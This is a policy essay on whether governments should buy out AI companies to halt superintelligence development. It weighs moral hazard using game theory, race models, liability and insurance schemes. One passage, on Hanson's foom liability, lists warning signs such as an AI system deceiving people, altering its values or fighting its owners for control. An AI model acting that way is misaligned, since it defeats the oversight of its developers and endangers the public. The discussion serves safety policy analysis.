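Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. They reject negotiation with the companies altogether. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, they caution governments against any plan that needs Altman's agreement, and they expect company leaders to loudly oppose the right plan. They also doubt that most of these leaders are honest enough to make deals with. They think investors would replace Altman if he tried to close OpenAI, and that another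 company or country would take its place if it did close.

Their draft treaty takes the same approach. It would ban large training runs, put clusters of more than sixteen leading AI chips under inspection, and require governments to penalise people who do forbidden research.

The moral hazard objection is strong against a voluntary buyout, in which each company could name its price or refuse. It is weaker when a government imposes a ban and then sets the compensation itself. When the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833, it fixed the total compensation by law and did not need each slave owner's consent. A government can order AI companies to stop and still pay them. In the United States, the Takings Clause may require payment if the government seizes their property.

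Whether to add a payment then depends partly on how much resistance it would remove. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before the leaders of the largest developers publicly supported a slower pace. If those leaders would accept a halt that applied to everyone, a law could achieve nearly as much without a large payment. But if investors and suppliers could block the law, as the plantation owners could have in the House of Lords, Trebilcock's argument for compensating them would apply.

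Yudkowsky and Soares's distrust of the companies also matters after a deal, because a developer could take money to stop training and then continue in secret or move the work to a country outside the agreement. The payer would need the same inspections of chips and data centres that the draft treaty requires, so a buyout could not replace enforcement even if every company wanted to sell.

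## When there may be no future left to influence

According to the moral hazard objection, a payer should accept harm now to prevent more harm later. That makes little sense if the harm now is human extinction. Suppose a government refuses to buy out AI developers, and one of them builds a superintelligence that kills everyone. The refusal cannot discourage later dangerous projects, because nobody will be alive to start them.

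Someone who gives this reply can grant that a payment would draw other people into dangerous work, but rejects the fourth premise, that the harm those people would add outweighs the good of ending the present harm. If everyone will die unless the government pays, refusing leaves nobody to benefit from better incentives.

The reply is decisive only if refusal is certain to end in extinction. Most people who worry about AI are less certain than that. If humanity might survive a refusal, the payer still has to think about later claimants.

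### The last town

The chain-store game, which the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978, involves a milder version of this problem. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes a chain with a branch in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a shop, and everyone can see what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the rival earns 1 elsewhere. If the rival opens a shop and the chain tolerates it, each earns 2. If the chain starts a price war, neither earns anything.

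The chain seems to have a good reason to fight early. Trockel imagines that it starts price wars in the first seven towns, which scares off the next nine rivals. It earns 9 × 5 = 45 in those nine towns, more than the 40 it would earn by tolerating rivals in all twenty.

In the last town, however, a price war costs the chain 2 and gains it nothing. Kreps and Wilson (1982) write in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that "there are no later entrants to demonstrate for". The chain therefore tolerates the last rival, who opens his shop because he knows it will. A price war in the nineteenth town could not keep the last rival out, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every rival opens a shop and the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he found deterrence more plausible than the logic that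 rules it out.

A government that refuses to pay, like a chain that fights a rival, accepts a loss now in the hope of discouraging others. If there are no others to discourage, it has no reason to refuse. The weakness in this reply is that a government known to pay whenever extinction threatens would encourage people to create that threat, just as the last rival enters because he knows the chain will give in.

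Kreps and Wilson found that a little doubt can restore deterrence. Suppose a rival gains as much from being tolerated as he loses in a price war, and rivals see a 10 per cent chance that the chain enjoys price wars. Rivals then stay out until only three towns are left. Even a 1 per cent chance keeps them out until the last six. A chain that doesn't enjoy price wars will still fight in the early towns, because giving in once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy them.

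A reputation for refusing can therefore be worth a lot even when everyone knows that a last case will come, though it is worth least when that case is close. Claimants may also doubt that a government will keep its policy when the stakes are high. President Reagan declared that there would be "no negotiation with terrorists of any kind". HKS Student Policy Review's *A Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the policy was short-lived, and that Reagan was a key figure in negotiations over hostages on a Trans World Airlines flight and in the Iran-Contra affair. Someone who endangered all of humanity would have even more reason to expect a government to give in.

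The analogy fails in one important respect. The number of towns in Selten's game is fixed, so the chain's choices cannot end the game. A government's decision whether to pay AI developers might determine whether there are any future cases at all, because refusing could make this the last one.

### Survival now against danger later

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Humanity survives the present danger with probability *p* if the government refuses to pay and *s* if it pays. If humanity survives, it faces a constant chance of extinction in each later century, which is *h*₀ after a refusal and *h*₁ after a payment. *h*₁ is higher because paying encourages other people to start dangerous projects.

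If the chance of extinction is *h* each century, the future lasts about 1/*h* centuries on average. A 1 per cent chance gives a hundred centuries. Paying therefore leads to a longer expected future when

*s*/*h*₁ > *p*/*h*₀, which means *s*/*p* > *h*₁/*h*₀.

The left side of the second inequality measures how much the payment improves the odds of surviving now, and the right side measures how much it multiplies the danger afterwards. As the reply claims, when *p* approaches zero, almost no increase in later danger would justify refusing to pay.

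| Chance of survival if the government refuses (*p*) | Chance of survival if it pays (*s*) | Largest acceptable rise in later danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | to 9.5 times its level |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 20% |

When refusal leaves an 80 per cent chance of survival, even a small moral hazard effect can outweigh the benefit of paying. Suppose the later risk of extinction after a refusal would be 1 per cent a century. Refusing then gives an expected future of 0.8 × 100 = 80 centuries. Paying gives 95 centuries if it sets no precedent, but only 80 if the later risk rises to about 1.19 per cent a century. If each extra project inspired by the precedent had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, one such project about every five centuries would cancel the benefit. If refusal left only a 10 per cent chance of survival,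 cancelling the benefit would take a new project about every twelve years.

The last two rows of the table show a payment that barely improves the odds. Buying out a single developer might have this result, because its rivals would continue. When the payment achieves so little, even someone very pessimistic about refusing to pay can accept only a modest increase in later danger.

### How long the precedent lasts

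Refusing comes out ahead in the model because the precedent set by paying is assumed to make every later century more dangerous. If paying raises the danger from 1 to 2 per cent per century for good, the expected future is only 47.5 centuries, compared with 80 after refusing. But suppose the danger doubles for just one century, after which people forget about the payment or governments learn to exclude new claimants. The expected future after paying is then about 94 centuries, and paying remains the better choice unless the danger in that one century rises above about 17 per cent.

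The history of slavery suggests a shorter effect. Dutch owners were still using the British precedent almost thirty years later, but Brazil abolished slavery in 1888 without paying slave owners anything. This is weak evidence about AI, because a payment of several trillion dollars would be much harder to forget. Still, an effect lasting decades is more plausible than one lasting ten thousand years.

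The answer also depends on whose future the payer cares about. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), selfish people discount the future by the sum of two yearly risks, their own death from ordinary causes and human extinction, and do not care which one kills them. Suppose ordinary causes carry a 2 per cent chance of death each year and extinction 0.01 per cent, which is about 1 per cent a century. If paying raises the chance of surviving the present danger from 80 to 95 per cent, people who care only about their own lives should accept a later risk of extinction almost 39 times as high, because they will probably die of ordinary causes first.

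So the precedent should worry people most if they care about distant generations. These people often think that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important. If they count the distant future as a reason to pay, they must also count the payment's effects on it.

The simple rule leaves out the price of the buyout, and how much the payer should spend depends on the level of later danger. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of preventing human extinction, uses almost the same formula. If each century is worth *v* and carries a risk *r* of extinction, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is then worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent. Raising the chance of surviving a present threat from 80 to 95 per cent, with no effect on later risk, therefore gains 0.6 centuries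 in the dangerous world and about 150 in the safe one. Someone who expects one extinction threat after another should be willing to pay less to escape the present one.

### What the payment has to achieve

The model depends on how much a payment would raise the chance of survival, which published estimates of the risk from AI do not measure. Scher and colleagues report that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent in 2023. They also cite a survey from that year in which 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

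If these estimates described what would happen after a refusal, Bengio's would give a *p* of 0.8, while Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect extinction, would put it close to zero. Bengio could then disagree with them about a buyout even if all three agreed on how many people it would tempt into dangerous work.

But *p* has to account for everything a government might do instead of paying, such as banning dangerous training without compensation. If that ban would pass and work as well as paying, *s* and *p* would be equal, and the danger of AI would be no reason to add a payment. The reply therefore needs evidence that the money itself would improve the odds, for example by overcoming resistance to a ban.

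Buying time is not enough by itself either. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a one-year pause in science when new discoveries could destroy civilisation. The pause postpones the dangerous period, but people still have to survive it. Similarly, if a buyout delays superintelligence by ten years and the chance of surviving its arrival remains 80 per cent, humanity gains ten years. If humanity's expected future is 10,000 years, a rise of little more than a tenth of one per cent in later danger would cancel that gain.

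A delay is worth much more if people use it to make AI safer. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose might last for decades. They suggest governments could lift it once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agreed that their methods worked, and strong controls against misuse were in place. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 95 per cent would require progress of that kind, whether or not the companies were paid.

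### Claimants who act before the emergency

The no-future reply leaves out the anticipation effect. A person who expects no payment may never create an emergency that would make a government feel compelled to pay.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows why, once a race has begun, the fear of dying may not stop people from risking extinction for money. Suppose that two laboratories are about to deploy a system that would earn the winner 100 but has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each would lose 1,000. A laboratory that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If its rival deploys first, it can expect −200. It is therefore 80 better off going first, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

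If the disaster is ten times worse, the two figures become −1,920 and −2,000, but the difference is still 80. The harm from the disaster cancels out because each laboratory suffers it whoever deploys. Tan calls the conditions in which competitors deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the possible disaster gets worse. This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan notes that in an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the situation before a race begins, mutual restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

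Even frightened developers who are already racing may need an outside force to stop them, so the chance of survival without intervention could be low. But fear might also fail to stop newcomers who joined the race hoping to be bought out, since they would then face the same incentives as everyone else.

Expecting a payment could also make an existing race more dangerous. If developers cut corners to improve their bargaining position, the chance of surviving with a payment might fall from 95 to 85 per cent. If a government that ruled out payment from the start would have had an 80 per cent chance, the acceptable rise in later danger would shrink from 19 to about 6 per cent. But in Tan's model, sharing enough of the winner's prize with the loser removes the pressure to deploy first, so expecting an equal payment could make a race safer.

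The same model can compare two policies before any emergency exists. Suppose an extinction-level emergency arises with probability *a* if governments are known to refuse, and *b* if they are known to pay. If humanity's chance of surviving an emergency is 80 per cent when governments refuse and 95 per cent when they pay, it dies out with probability 0.2*a* under the policy of refusing and 0.05*b* under the policy of paying. Paying is safer as long as *b* is less than four times *a*. If the chance of an emergency is 10 per cent under the policy of refusing, the prospect of payment would have to raise it above 40 per cent for refusing to be safer. If refusal leaves only a 10 per cent chance of survival, paying is safer as long as *b* is less than eighteen times *a*.

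These limits are generous, but they ignore the effect on later centuries. They also apply to a policy announced in advance, which would now come too late to keep out today's frontier developers.

Tan argues that legal liability might restrain a developer even though nobody could collect damages after extinction, because the developer cannot know beforehand whether a failure would kill everyone or do lesser harm for which a court could hold it responsible. A government policy of refusing to pay could likewise discourage dangerous work, even if nobody would survive the worst case to see the policy carried out.

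Economists do not assume that governments should want a policy of never negotiating with terrorists. Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to ask when a government would choose to bind itself to one. A government that did so would face the problem of time inconsistency in an emergency, because keeping its word could then lead to everyone's death.

### Tallinn's investments

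Under functional decision theory, someone in this position should ask which policy would have been best, even after the policy has failed to prevent the threat. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of Anthropic's first investors, has applied a loose version of this idea to himself. Critics ask why he invests in AI if it worries him. He believes the companies would have raised the money anyway, and he spends the proceeds on AI safety. But he conceded in an online discussion that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, by which he meant considering a policy for everyone in a similar position, not just a single act.

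The concession matters because Tallinn's defence resembles the case for making an exception for AI. One investor's money may change very little, and one payment may do little harm if it prevents extinction. But if every investor reasons like Tallinn, dangerous companies can easily raise money. Similarly, if every government pays when its own case looks exceptional, claimants can count on being paid.

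Tallinn had mentioned Wei Dai's decision not to invest in Anthropic, but Dai did not endorse using the theory in this way. He suspected that people reason so differently that one person's choice is linked to hardly anyone else's, and he preferred to rely mainly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. If he is right, a government should not treat its own decision as though it determined what other governments will do. But claimants can still judge from a government's record and interests whether it is likely to pay, so a government has reason to worry about being predictable even without an unusual decision theory.

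### Anyone can claim to be the last

If governments pay only when extinction is at stake, someone whose project threatens a smaller disaster has a reason to make it more dangerous, or to say that it is. In the model, a government that knows refusing to pay leaves an 80 per cent chance of survival will accept a 19 per cent increase in later danger. If the developer convinces the government that the chance is only 10 per cent, it will accept a 9.5-fold increase. The developer could do this with alarming forecasts, or by dropping safety measures so that the forecasts came true.

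The risk also accumulates with each payment. If humanity has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each emergency in which the government pays, its chance of surviving five of them is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Refusing the first claimant would be slightly safer if it left an 80 per cent chance of survival and deterred the other four. If refusing left only a 10 per cent chance, paying every time would be safer unless there were more than 44 emergencies.

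This comparison favours refusing as much as possible, because it assumes that one refusal deters everyone else. Refusal would not deter people who would build the dangerous technology even without a buyout, and refusing them would only add its own risk to the risk they already pose. A claimant may also have a reputation to protect. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson study a monopolist and a single rival who can enter repeatedly, each unsure of what the other stands to gain. Both may keep fighting at a loss in the hope that the other will give in first. In a price war they would lose money while they waited, but in a dispute over a technology that could kill everyone, the contest might end in disaster before either side gave way.

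The government should therefore check a claim of extinction against evidence independent of the claimant. It should also ask whether paying would leave anyone able to make the same demand again. Even if a developer is right that there will be no next time if the government refuses, there may still be one if it pays.

### When humanity survives but nobody can claim

Even if humanity survives, there may be no later claimants for a payment to encourage. Suppose governments enforce a worldwide ban on building superintelligence and compensate the developers. Nobody could then enter the business to claim the same payment, as with coal plants in Germany. If nobody in any other field can profit from the precedent either, *h*₁ equals *h*₀, and paying gives a longer expected future whenever *s* is greater than *p*.

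This is a stronger argument for paying than the no-future reply, because it applies even when refusing to pay would not be close to suicidal. A buyout that raised the chance of survival from 80 to 82 per cent would pass the test, leaving aside its price. Without the ban, the same buyout would fail if it increased later danger by more than 2.5 per cent.

The ban would have to last. Scher and colleagues want their restrictions to remain until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They would enforce them with sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt forbidden projects. They warn that advances in AI capabilities or development methods would make the agreement less effective. If the ban collapsed after ten years, people could start dangerous projects again, and they would remember that governments had paid the last developers to stop.

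There might also be no later claimants because the technology can be built only once. Tan assumes that the first country or company to develop artificial general intelligence will gain such a decisive advantage that coming second is worth almost nothing. If the winner could also prevent everyone else from building a rival system, no later developer could threaten to build one and demand a buyout. Payments made during the race would then set no precedent for a later race, although the prospect of being paid could still draw people into this one before it ended.

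AI development is far from certain to end this way. In 2025 Chinese companies were close behind American ones, so an early lead had not yet shut out competitors. *High risk, low reward* considers a broader version of the same hope, that extinction risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. That assumption would make preventing extinction now much more valuable, but the paper argues that it is not well supported. A government that skipped an enforced ban because it expected the danger to pass would be relying on the same assumption. If the danger did not pass, later developers could ask for the same payment.

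## Ways to pay without inviting the next claim

A government that pays can choose terms that give other people little reason to seek the same deal. It will probably need several conditions, because a rule that discourages newcomers may not stop an incumbent from holding out for more.

### Cut-off dates and old valuations

A cut-off date limits payment to people who were already in the business on a certain day. If that day comes before any talk of a buyout, nobody can have entered the business to qualify. Valuing each business as of the same day also removes the reason to expand before the deal. British commissioners valued slave owners' claims this way, using average prices from the years before the Act.

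It is hard to choose the date on which to base the price. Suppose an AI company was worth $200 billion before anyone discussed a buyout and is worth $1 trillion now. Its owners will refuse $200 billion if they have a choice, and recent investors would lose most of their money even if they had never heard of the buyout. But paying $1 trillion would reward whatever the company did in the meantime to raise its price. As a compromise, the payer could raise the old value in line with the share prices of similar companies that do not qualify for the buyout. If those prices had doubled, it would offer $400 billion. This works only if such companies exist and the buyout does not affect their share prices.

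A cut-off date also does little to protect the next payer, because people who start a different dangerous business today may expect a future government to pick a later date. A rule against claims for money invested after a credible public warning would apply to them too. But Altman warned about superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the rule might exclude everything investors ever put into either company, which would come close to refusing to pay.

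### Paying less than the business is worth

If the payer only refunds what owners have spent, someone who enters just to be bought out gains nothing. But a refund still protects an investor who hopes the business will succeed, because it covers part of the loss from a ban. To keep investors from building the $8 million plant in the earlier example, which faces a possible ban, the government would have to refund less than about 42 per cent of its cost.

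Refunds also encourage waste. A developer that expects to recover its spending has less reason to bargain over the price of chips, and might overpay a supplier in which its owners hold shares. The payer would need to audit the developer's accounts and exclude recent spending from the refund.

The main drawback of a low payment is that owners will resist it. If they have spent $100 billion on a company worth $1.5 trillion, they will fight a law that only returns their money. In the United States, a discount is legally safer if the government only restricts the company instead of taking it over.

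### Offers that shrink with delay

An offer that falls each year removes the reason to hold out. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year and a law will force it to close in five years without compensation, so staying open is worth $50 million. The government offers $52 million for closing now, $40 million next year, and $12 million less each year after that. Waiting a year would bring the firm 10 + 40 = $50 million, so it closes at once. If the offer stayed at $52 million, the firm would gain another $10 million for every year it waited.

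The final deadline is essential, as it was in the German coal auctions. Without it, owners can let the offer lapse and keep operating, and the government will be tempted to offer more. A falling offer can also force owners to accept a price they dispute in good faith. The government could avoid this by letting them close immediately and argue about the price in court afterwards.

*Exit Incentives for Carbon Emissive Firms* shows what happens when the regulator relies on payment alone. In the model, an industry's production tends to grow but fluctuates at random, and the damage rises faster than production. At each moment the regulator offers a payment *Y*, which a firm receives in proportion to its market share *λ*. Each firm chooses the exit date *τ* that maximises the expected value of

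∫₀^*τ* *e*^(−*ρt*) *πλX*ₜ d*t* + *λe*^(−*ρτ*) *Y*_*τ*.

The first term is the firm's profit until it leaves, where *X* is the industry's production, *π* is the firm's profit per unit and *ρ* is the rate at which it discounts the future. The second term is the payment it receives when it leaves.

Any firm can accept any offer, so the regulator has to start low and raise the payment later to get the more profitable firms to leave. In the paper's oil example, larger firms are also more profitable per barrel, so the biggest polluters leave last. A separate offer to each firm gives a better overall result, but the regulator would have to know how profitable each one is.

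With a single oil company and a discount rate of 3 per cent, a regulator that could order production to stop without paying would do so after 6.5 years on average. A regulator that has to pay waits about 20 years, and the expected payment is $159 trillion in today's money. It waits longer because it counts the payment as a loss but doesn't count the owners' gain. If it treated the payment as a transfer, as Michelman did, it would stop production at the same time whether or not it had to pay.

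The model also assumes that no firm can enter the industry, expand its market share to claim more, or return after leaving. The results show how holding out can delay a buyout, but not whether the payment would attract new firms. They apply best to a buyout combined with a well-enforced ban on new firms.

### Banning newcomers and paying workers

A ban on newcomers stops people from entering an industry to collect a buyout and from replacing the firms that close. Apart from the cost of enforcement, its main drawback is that it protects incumbents from competition. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion if rivals can still enter and $150 billion if they can't. A government that imposes the ban before valuing the company will pay an extra $50 billion because of the ban. It should set the valuation first, then impose the ban without notice so that nobody can rush to enter.

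Paying workers instead of owners removes the incentive for investors. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, took this approach in a proposed House resolution on a possible collapse of the AI market. It urges Congress to refuse extra money to failing companies and to support "all harmed Americans instead".

Workers can respond to incentives too. If a researcher earning $500,000 a year would receive two years' pay when the company closed, a 10 per cent chance of closure would be worth $100,000. That could persuade the researcher to take the job, so the payer would also need a cut-off date for hiring. Paying only workers would also leave owners with the same reasons to oppose the law. Many staff at AI companies are also owners because they hold shares, and compensating them for the lost value of those shares would still reward investment.

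### Raising the money from the industry

If companies pay for buyouts through a levy, entering the industry becomes less attractive. In the earlier example of a $12 million plant, investors would build if they saw more than a 40 per cent chance of a buyout. A levy of $2 million on opening the plant raises that threshold to 80 per cent, and with a levy of $3 million investors would not build even if a buyout were certain.

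A levy also falls on companies that never wanted a buyout, and it raises money only while the industry keeps running. It could not pay every frontier developer the full value of its business, because the money would come from the same companies being bought out. It is better suited to paying a few companies to leave while others continue, but for AI much of the danger would remain.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary way to raise money from AI companies. A "matchmaker" would arrange deals in which companies share computing power, data or research, and charge a fee for each deal. Companies would join because finding a suitable partner and agreeing terms without revealing secrets is expensive to do on their own. Any that bypassed the matchmaker would lose access to future deals.

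Cooperation would also speed up AI, so the fee is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they impose on others. Leaving aside running costs, it is

fee = *λe*^(−*λτ*) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ*.

Here *λ* is the rate at which safety research progresses, not market share, and *τ* is the number of years of research before a system is deployed. *D* is the damage if the system proves unsafe. Cooperation multiplies the laboratories' value by *k*, and that value grows at a yearly rate *μ*. The first factor is how much each lost year of research reduces the chance that the system is safe, and the last is roughly how many years the deal brings deployment forward.

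Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *τ* is ten years, *μ* is 20 per cent, and a deal adds 1 per cent to the value of two laboratories together worth $3 trillion. Deployment comes about 0.1 years sooner, which lowers the chance of safety by 0.37 percentage points. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the fee is $3.7 billion, and the laboratories accept because they gain $30 billion from the deal. They refuse if a disaster would cost $100 trillion, because the fee is then about $370 billion.

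Larger deals do not help, because the gain and the fee rise together. With these numbers, the laboratories will cooperate only if a disaster would cost less than about $8 trillion. The gains seem unlikely to comfortably exceed a fee that has to reflect a risk of extinction, although Kapelko expects them to comfortably exceed any reasonable fee. If the fee exceeded the gains, the laboratories would carry on separately and the matchmaker would raise nothing.

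The fees would pay for alignment research. Kapelko proves that, under certain assumptions, enough of this research would eventually eliminate Tan's "suicide region", in which competitors deploy systems despite an expected loss. But the plan fails if too much of the research also makes AI more capable, and arranging more deals would not fix that. Government AI programmes could also ignore the matchmaker. The plan pays nobody to stop, so newcomers have no buyout to hope for, but it does not end the dangerous work either.

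### Making developers pay in advance

Charging AI developers for the danger they create would discourage newcomers by lowering their expected profit. Nate Soares suggested such a charge in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023). An AI company would pay the people whose lives it puts at risk, and would pay less if it behaved more safely. It would have to pay before any disaster, because nobody could collect after extinction. This makes the payment a charge for imposing a risk rather than insurance in the usual sense.

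The price would be hard to set. In the comments on *Apocalypse insurance*, one reader used a forecast that gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing an apocalypse before 2100, and valued the world at twenty times its yearly output. If output is about $100 trillion a year, the risk costs $7.6 trillion, or roughly $100 billion a year. With Bengio's 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, the same method gives $400 trillion, which is more than a hundred times what Anthropic and OpenAI are worth, so charging it would amount to a ban. Soares did not expect governments to adopt the scheme, and called for them to enforce a shutdown instead.

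The economist Robin Hanson would charge developers after smaller accidents. His proposal, *Foom Liability*, is named after "foom", a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself until nobody can control it. Hanson thinks that for every such catastrophe there are probably many near misses, such as a system that tries to escape its owners' control and fails. Developers who caused harm in a near miss would owe damages even if they had been careful, according to the formula

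*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*.

*H* is the harm to victims, and the government chooses the numbers *M* and *F*. *N* is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The system may have improved itself, acted as an agent, worked across a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceived people, greatly changed its values, stolen property, or fought its owners for control. The eighth sign is that its owners monitored it negligently. The table shows what a developer would owe for $40 million of harm if *M* were $10 million and *F* were 3.

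| Warning signs | Damages |
|---|---|
| 0 | $50 million |
| 2 | $450 million |
| 5 | $12 billion |
| 8 | $328 billion |

Hanson later added that some of the money should go to a much wider group than the victims. Otherwise, people could profit from being harmed, which would create another moral hazard.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes a different calculation, in which a developer whose system had created a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would owe a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy. That total would be spread across cases in which courts can compensate someone. This ties the penalty more closely to the danger, but a court would have to estimate the chance of extinction, whereas under Hanson's formula it would only have to count warning signs. Both approaches depend on a smaller accident happening first and people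 finding out about it.

Damages this large could bankrupt a developer, so Hanson would require insurance. A supporting post, also titled *Foom liability*, suggests cover of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious laboratories. That may be more than insurers can provide. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also argues that firms are less careful and less willing to buy insurance when they expect government help. Suppose a developer faces a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $20 billion claim. It should be willing to spend up to $200 million a year to remove that risk, but only $100 million if it expects the government to cover half. After an accident, a government might bail the company out directly, pay for the emergency response, compensate victims, or give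 the company favourable loans and contracts. Trout thinks governments increasingly see AI as too important to let fail, but notes that a disaster could bring harsh regulation instead, as it did for nuclear power.

An explicit limit on government help may work better than a refusal to help that nobody believes. According to Trout, American programmes for nuclear accidents and terrorism led private firms to buy more insurance by offering clearly defined public support. But the terrorism programme charged roughly the same rates whatever the risk, and there is evidence that it made insurers less careful. For AI, Trout recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer that the developers own jointly, which would give each a financial reason to monitor how careful the others are.

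### What an unpaid ban costs

In the exit-payment model, a regulator gets the best result by closing firms without compensation. But this regulator can enforce its order at no cost, whereas real owners can resist a ban before and after it becomes law.

Suppose a ban would cost the owners of AI companies $1 trillion, and a lobbying campaign could reduce its chance of passing from 60 to 50 per cent. The campaign would be worth up to $100 billion to them. If the law compensated them for half their loss, the campaign would be worth only up to $50 billion. Delay can also be dangerous. If each year of further development carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, a three-year delay in passing the ban adds nearly 6 percentage points to the risk.

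Compensation can also help enforce the ban if the government pays it in instalments. Suppose a company could gain $30 billion by secretly training a new model, and inspectors have a one in four chance of catching it. If getting caught would cost it $200 billion in future instalments, its expected loss is $50 billion, which is more than the gain, so it has good reason to comply. A $200 billion fine would deter it equally well in theory, but a company with no business left could not pay it.

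The government should pay owners only for the delay and evasion that compensation would prevent, not whatever they ask. If lobbying against a ban brings compensation, other industries will learn to lobby, so the payment creates a new incentive even if it attracts no newcomers to the banned industry. Prison sentences for executives might also prevent secret work more cheaply.

### Making "never again" believable

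A government could announce that a buyout was a one-time exception, but people have good reason to doubt such promises. The time inconsistency that makes the first claim hard to refuse will also make the next one hard to refuse, and by then the government will have shown that it sometimes pays.

American politicians faced a similar problem in late 2026 when they tried to rule out bailouts for AI companies. A bailout keeps a failing company alive, while a buyout ends a harmful activity, but both depend on what people expect the government to do under pressure. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Senator Schiff (2026) promised that taxpayers would not rescue the industry. He also recalled that in 2008, officials who had called the mortgage crisis contained later begged Congress for a bailout, and Congress reluctantly agreed. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution*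 (2026) reports that he planned to put the promise in a Senate resolution. Luckey (2026) notes in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* that Casar's House resolution would not be binding.

Even a binding law would not settle the matter, because a later Congress could repeal it. Governments can also help the industry in less obvious ways. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that a bill then before Congress was already full of favours to the industry. Congress's promises will not reassure or frighten investors much if they agree.

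A government's promise not to pay future claimants is easier to believe if keeping it does less harm. If the law already lets the government halt a dangerous project immediately, it can refuse to pay without letting the harm continue. Inspectors and emergency powers may therefore discourage future claimants more than a declaration that there will be no more buyouts. Refusing an early claimant whose project poses little danger would also help, because others would see that the government sometimes keeps its promise. Requiring several countries to approve any future buyout would slow payment, but in a real emergency they might all agree.

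A government could also cap future compensation by law at a fixed share of what owners spent before the first serious warning, rather than rule out payment altogether. It could then offer something in an emergency without breaking its word. Owners might still demand more, and the government might give in. But if it kept to the cap in the first buyout, someone hoping to start a dangerous business and be paid to close it would expect to lose money, even if he was certain that the government would pay again.
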